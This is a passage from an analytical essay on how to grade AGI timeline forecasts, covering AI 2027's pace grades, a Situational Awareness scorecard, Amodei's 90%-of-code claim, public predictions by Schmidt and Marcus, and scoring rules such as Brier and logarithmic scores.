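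A more direct test is due in 2030, when the tournament's next group of questions resolves. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the book *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have considered that outcome nine times as likely as the superforecasters did. The opposite outcome would barely separate the two groups, because the superforecasters considered it only 1.09 times as likely as the experts did.

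## Scenarios and public claims graded after the fact

AI Digest's respondents and the LEAP panel answered fixed questions with deadlines. The best-known AGI forecasts are less specific; some are stories set in a particular year, and many are remarks from interviews. A grader first has to decide what the forecaster claimed, for what date, and what would count as its coming true. Two graders can disagree about all three.

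### What the date in *AI 2027* meant

*AI 2027* follows the fictional company OpenBrain as its AI takes over coding, then research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors wrote the scenario because they knew of no good one that followed events all the way through.

Because a scenario needs dates, *AI 2027* uses its authors' most likely year rather than their medians, which were later. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning that AI would advance more slowly in about four out of five futures.

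If that was a good estimate, the authors should have expected progress to fall behind the scenario. Lifland expected it to fall far behind. His median date for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply, was 2030. The scenario reaches that milestone in March 2027, 23 months after publication, while the middle of 2030 is 63 months after publication. If his median were right, AI would progress toward the milestone at about 37% of the scenario's speed.

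### A speed relative to the scenario

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It uses a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it was half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI's had reached that level only by October, after six months, which gives a pace of about 0.33 (two divided by six).

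If a measure hasn't reached the predicted level, a grader can compare its actual gain with the predicted gain. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software fixes, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points rather than 13, so progress was about 0.19 times as fast as predicted.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
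| Leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18bn | About $20bn | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500bn in June | Reached by October | Behind |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace | Depends on the curve |
| AI's speed-up of software research | At the end of the year, about what the authors had assumed for its start | Behind |
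| Growth in computation | Roughly as predicted, except perhaps for the largest training run | Mostly on pace |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months | Miss |

The time horizon has two grades because the authors published a graph that contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their April 2025 model that matches the scenario. The first figure is the fair grade for the forecast because readers saw the graph, but the second is better evidence of whether the model worked.

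The grade for research speed-up has a different problem: it depends on a starting estimate that the authors later decided was too high. They wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI. Suppose they assumed a speed-up of 1.2 at the start of the year, but the true figure was 1.0 and then rose to 1.2. The measured progress would be zero, although AI's contribution grew all year. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project called the grade arguably too harsh. By November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group estimated that AI-driven acceleration was about five months ahead of the scenario.

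The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. As predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants but few people used them, and coding agents started to make substantial changes on their own. Other passages were easy to get right, and the authors acknowledge that their account of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

Some readers thought these grades too generous. One pointed out that, on the project's own graph, the scenario's model for late 2025 needs an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work. No real model was close to that, yet the authors had marked the passages about the scenario's model as mostly correct. Another objected to grading the biological weapons prediction as on track. The authors had based that grade on OpenAI and Anthropic raising their official risk levels, but the companies had done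 so largely as a precaution.

### How the choice of average changes the verdict

The project estimates that overall progress in 2025 was 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. It reached this figure by grouping the predictions into categories and then combining the categories. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The figures differ because seven of the 15 predictions are about computation, which mostly kept pace. If those seven had a pace of 1 and the other eight averaged 0.53, the mean of all 15 would be 0.75. But if the other eight were grouped into four categories, each averaging 0.53, and computation were a fifth, the mean of the categories would be only 0.62.

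The scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, runs through 2027, starting 21 months after publication and ending after 33. Dividing those numbers by the actual pace of progress relative to the scenario's gives new dates, which depend on which pace figure the reader picks.

| Average | Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest | 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
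| Categories, highest | 66% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 results therefore give starting dates up to 11 months apart and finishing dates 18 months apart. The authors prefer categories because they are mainly uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computation, and they can track capability directly. That reason is sensible, and it is easier to trust because using categories gave them the lower grade.

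Even so, an average may be the wrong basis for a date. If automated coding needs several ingredients, it can't arrive until the slowest one is ready. Averaging speeds also gives a different answer from averaging durations. If one measure moves at the scenario's pace and another at half that pace, the average pace is 0.75, so 12 months of the scenario should take 16 months. But the first measure takes 12 months and the second takes 24, for an average of 18.

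The authors also expect growth in computation and staff to slow. Allowing for this delayed their projected takeoff from a range of late 2027 to mid-2029 to a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### The higher grade of August 2026

The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, partly because of a strong year. The authors thought the scenario's "Coding Automation" section, which covers early 2026, was very accurate. Revenue was well above what the scenario predicted. In the scenario, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's was around $65 billion, according to Todd.

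But the authors had also changed the list of predictions. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computation predictions for late 2025, and they split the research speed-up into public and internal estimates. Dropping one bad result can raise an average a lot. For example, if five predictions had paces of 0.19, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, removing the 0.19 would raise the mean from 0.64 to 0.75. Dropping the computation predictions probably had the opposite effect, since most of those were on pace. To find out how much of the rise was real, someone would have to regrade the old list with the new data.

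Removing expired predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but not for recording the authors' accuracy, because old misses still count toward it.

The authors say their biggest error was their prediction about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen as a measure showed no increase, but AI seems much more prominent to them than a year earlier, and they wonder whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right, but a forecaster who changes the measure after seeing the result can make almost any prediction look correct. They were also wrong about China. In the scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but the authors had seen no sign of that. Their estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was closer, since the Epoch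 Capabilities Index put the gap at around four months.

Forecasters who grade themselves decide which sentences count as predictions, how to interpret them and which to drop. Here the grade also affects the next forecast. Kokotajlo took a pace of 75% to imply an automated coder in mid-2027 and moved his forecast a month earlier in response. A generous grade would have made his new forecast too early. The project reduces this risk by publishing its reasoning and a spreadsheet of the 2025 results, which a sceptic could use to calculate a different grade.

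### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A scorecard from mid-2026 gives a verdict on each of eight predictions in the essay rather than estimating the pace of progress.

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
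| Computation and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track |
| Open models fade and US companies keep a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| Intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

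Verdicts are easier to understand than a pace multiplier, but they don't show how far off a prediction was. The summary figure again depends on which predictions one counts. Aschenbrenner is right on three of the four predictions with a verdict (75%), but on only three of all eight (38%). "On track" is also a weaker result than "correct".

The one "wrong" verdict depends on how the claim is read. Open models were three to six months behind the best private ones, so the broad claim that they would fade was wrong, though the narrower claim that the very best models would stay private was still true. The grader judged the broad claim because the essay's policy advice depends on it, and promised to reconsider the verdict if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models. Stating that condition in advance makes it harder for a grader to change standards later.

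Much of Aschenbrenner's success so far has been in predicting trends in computation and investment, which someone who thought AGI was decades away could also have predicted. The essay's distinctive claim is that these trends make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible." That claim is still unresolved, and even if 2027 ends without AGI, it may be impossible to mark wrong, because the phrase could mean a 20% chance or a 60% chance.

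### What makes a claim gradable

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions in each edition and grades them in the next. Each prediction must specify an event, a threshold and a deadline. The editors never change the wording after publication, and they explain every grade. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

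Partial hits are predictions that got the direction right but missed a condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. How graders treat them matters a lot, especially for the newest set.

| Predictions | Partial hits count as nothing | As half | As full hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| The 10 made in 2025 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

The report's results for 2025 were worse or slightly better than its overall record, depending on the column. The editors grade their own work and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

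In many of their misses, they got the direction right but the date wrong. These still need to count as misses, because forecasters who could wait indefinitely for an event would rarely have to admit a mistake. In 2018 they predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, although chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022.

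Even this careful record is hard to score because its predictions have no probabilities attached. A 48% hit rate is excellent if each event had a 20% chance and terrible if each had an 80% chance. The editors say that most of their predictions were of unlikely events, but that is too vague to calculate a proper score.

A prediction that reads only "AGI 2027" would fail nearly all these tests. It gives a year but no definition or probability, and it could mean during 2027 or by the start of that year. In December 2027, a grader using Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" and one requiring the full range of human cognition, as Hassabis does, might reach opposite verdicts about the same system. The writers in *Nature* who thought AGI had already arrived would have marked the prediction correct before 2027 began.

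### Amodei's 90% of code

The same tests apply to remarks by company leaders and their critics. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. The forecast includes a number and a deadline, September 2025, but doesn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

About a month after the deadline, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) examined the claim. Its estimates draw partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff.

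| What "the code" covers | Share written by AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software | Not estimated, but probably well below 90% | Clear miss |
| Lines merged into Anthropic's shared code | About 50% | Miss |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Arguable |
| Merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Hit |

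Amodei said in an interview that autumn that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether AI wrote 90% of all the company's code, he said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". He was now defending only the easiest version of the claim. The prediction was wrong even if we give him the benefit of the doubt about whose code he meant and judge it by the code merged at Anthropic, which is a reasonable standard.

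Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, whose median for fully automated research engineering was early 2032, had correctly expected Amodei's prediction to fail. He interprets Amodei's "three to six months" as a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives Amodei a Brier score of 0.42. Greenblatt thinks he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, where a bit is a factor of two in the probability given to the actual result. Since Amodei's implied probability of failure was 35%, Greenblatt's would have been a little more than 70%. He didn't publish that number in advance, so the margin is his own estimate.

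Amodei also said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all code. Redwood notes that people often leave out the "may" when they quote him. The claim can hardly be wrong with that word included, so he deserves neither blame nor credit for it.

### Schmidt, Marcus and other public claims

In *2025 in AI predictions*, the LessWrong writer jessicata collected public claims from all sides and graded those that had come due. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thought it likely that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Todd dates this forecast to July 2025 and reports that Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

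By the following summer, AI had settled questions that specialists had failed to resolve. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that another model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, on 19 July, and that others had verified the result by the next morning. Schmidt was right and on time if a world-class mathematician only needs to solve such problems, but he was probably too early if one must also choose important questions and develop new theories. He didn't specify which he meant, so he should get less credit than if he had named a type of problem.

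Marcus gave no date or probability either, but "fantasy" must mean that the chance was very small. That judgement looks poor except under the most demanding definition. The mathematician Daniel Litt was more careful in a July 2025 comment reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not "clearly on the horizon", but that some or all of the obstacles might soon fall or already have fallen. His statement is hard to mark wrong even now, because he described the evidence at the time and allowed for rapid change.

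Litt also made a gradable bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Besiroglu bet that within five years AI could write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. The odds were 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour. If that means Litt staked three times as much, the bet is fair at a 25% chance of success, which suggests that Besiroglu thought the chance was higher and Litt thought it was lower.

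Marcus did better with a specific claim. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his longer bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. jessicata marked this correct and thought AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, understanding what it reads. A reader argued that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably also do another, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but two would still be within Marcus's limit.

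Schmidt did worse with a claim about jobs. On 10 April 2025 he predicted that AI would replace most programmers within a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. By the deadline many programmers had stopped writing most of their code by hand, but they still had jobs. Todd found no large effect on employment even in October 2026. Schmidt's prediction was wrong unless "replace programmers" only means "write the code".

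Schmidt and Marcus each have one prediction that held up and one that didn't, so grading only one claim from either man would be misleading.

#### Why public claims look too optimistic

Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, only Marcus's was correct, and one other was partly correct. Eight of the nine wrong predictions were overestimates of AI. Todd, however, concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months.

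Both can be right because they looked at different people. As jessicata acknowledges, people who make striking claims about the next year are more likely to think AI is about to become very impressive. Todd relied largely on surveys and panels that asked everyone the same question, including people who would never have announced a forecast. Public claims are therefore a poor guide to what informed people expected, and a forecaster who is more accurate than those claims isn't necessarily more accurate than a panel.

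Todd makes an exception for company leaders. He found them slightly too optimistic, and says that anyone who had expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. He fitted this rule to past claims, so it needs to be tested on claims that are still open. One is Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, about two years ahead. If that forecast also took one to three times as long as predicted, powerful AI could arrive anytime from late 2026 to early 2031. That range covers most short and medium timelines, and a rule about six-month claims may not apply to two-year ones.

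The leaders' predictions about the economy have been less accurate. In August 2026 Sam Altman admitted that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. He was talking about how soon AI would disrupt software companies and the economy, and did not withdraw his forecasts of what AI could do. Hanania makes the same distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes it more puzzling to him that they have not been right about growth and jobs.

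### Grading a forecast by what people believe later

A forecast date for AGI can't be graded until it passes or AGI arrives, so people often compare it with current opinion instead. In January 2026 newspapers treated Kokotajlo's move to a later date as if a prediction about 2027 had failed, though that year had not begun. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard makes the opposite mistake when it adds that expert medians have been moving towards Aschenbrenner's date. Lifland wrote in August that his old median of 2030 for a superhuman coder "looks more right" than the December 2028 date from his model at the time. Neither date has arrived, so he was comparing an old forecast with his newer beliefs.

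Suppose that in January 2025 one person predicted AGI at the start of 2028 and another at the start of 2039. A reader grades each prediction by its distance from the Metaculus date for the first general AI system.

| When the reader grades | Metaculus date | 2028 forecast is off by | 2039 forecast is off by | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | July 2031 | 3.5 years | 7.5 years | 2028 |
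| January 2026 | November 2033 | 5.8 years | 5.2 years | 2039 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 4.8 years | 6.3 years | 2028 |

The forecast that seems to be winning changes twice, although neither has come due and AGI has not arrived. The early date is still neither refuted nor confirmed, despite the skeptical mood of late 2025 and the shorter timelines of 2026.

People may have had good reason to change their minds after seeing new results, and those results are evidence. Weak transfer from maths to messy work was a real setback in 2025, and useful coding agents were an advance. But a grader who has already counted the results should not also count the change of opinion they caused.

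In 2025 Matthew Barnett, a researcher sceptical of sudden economic change, predicted that US economic growth would not exceed 15% in any year up to 2029, but that *AI 2027* would look roughly correct "based on vibes" until about then. Both predictions are holding up so far, though neither is settled. Barnett therefore expected the scenario to seem right for years even though he thought it would fail. If events are about as likely to match the scenario whether or not AGI is near, the match can't help to decide whether AGI is near.

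Later events can also make a forecast that was too early look correct. In 2024 the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about eight months after his deadline. The proof is a reason to take his general view of AI and mathematics more seriously, but his forecast for 2025 still counts as a miss.

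### Credit before the date arrives

An unresolved AGI forecast can earn partial credit if the forecaster also predicted events on the way to AGI that a rival thought less likely. The probability of fast progress followed by AGI is the probability of fast progress multiplied by the probability of AGI given fast progress. The logarithmic score turns this product into a sum, so a grader can score the first part now and the second later.

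Suppose one person gave fast AI progress by the end of 2026 a 50% chance, and gave AGI by 2030 a 60% chance if that happened. Another person gave 20% and 10% for the same two forecasts. Suppose progress then turns out to be fast.

| Stage | Her probability | Rival's probability | Her lead on the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress by the end of 2026 | 50% | 20% | +0.92 |
| Then AGI by 2030 | 60% | 10% | +1.79 |
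| Or no AGI by 2030 | 40% | 90% | −0.81 |

Today she leads her rival by 0.92, about a third of the lead of 2.71 she would have if AGI had also arrived. If it doesn't arrive by 2030, her lead will shrink to 0.11. Her early success counts, but she and her rival disagree mostly about the second stage.

She would get no credit for the first stage if her rival had also given fast progress a 50% chance. Epoch AI points out in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that a rival who distrusts benchmarks as a guide to AGI might well do that.

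Long forecasts can gain or lose credibility in the same way. In 2025 Ege Erdil said that extrapolating AI revenue growth implied full automation of remote work within ten years, but he put the chance of that happening at only 30%. Revenue has since grown faster than almost anyone predicted, which counts somewhat against his longer timeline. AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP, but this hardly supports his forecast, since both sides expected no large effect by now.

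On this basis, *AI 2027* deserves some credit for its predictions about coding agents and revenue, which forecasters in AI Digest's survey badly underestimated. It deserves little for its predictions about computation, which rivals could have made equally well. Its wrong predictions about China and public attention make the scenario less accurate, but they matter less for estimating when AGI will arrive. Nobody can yet grade its central claim, that automated coding leads to superintelligence within about a year. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project expected that, even by the end of the year, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.
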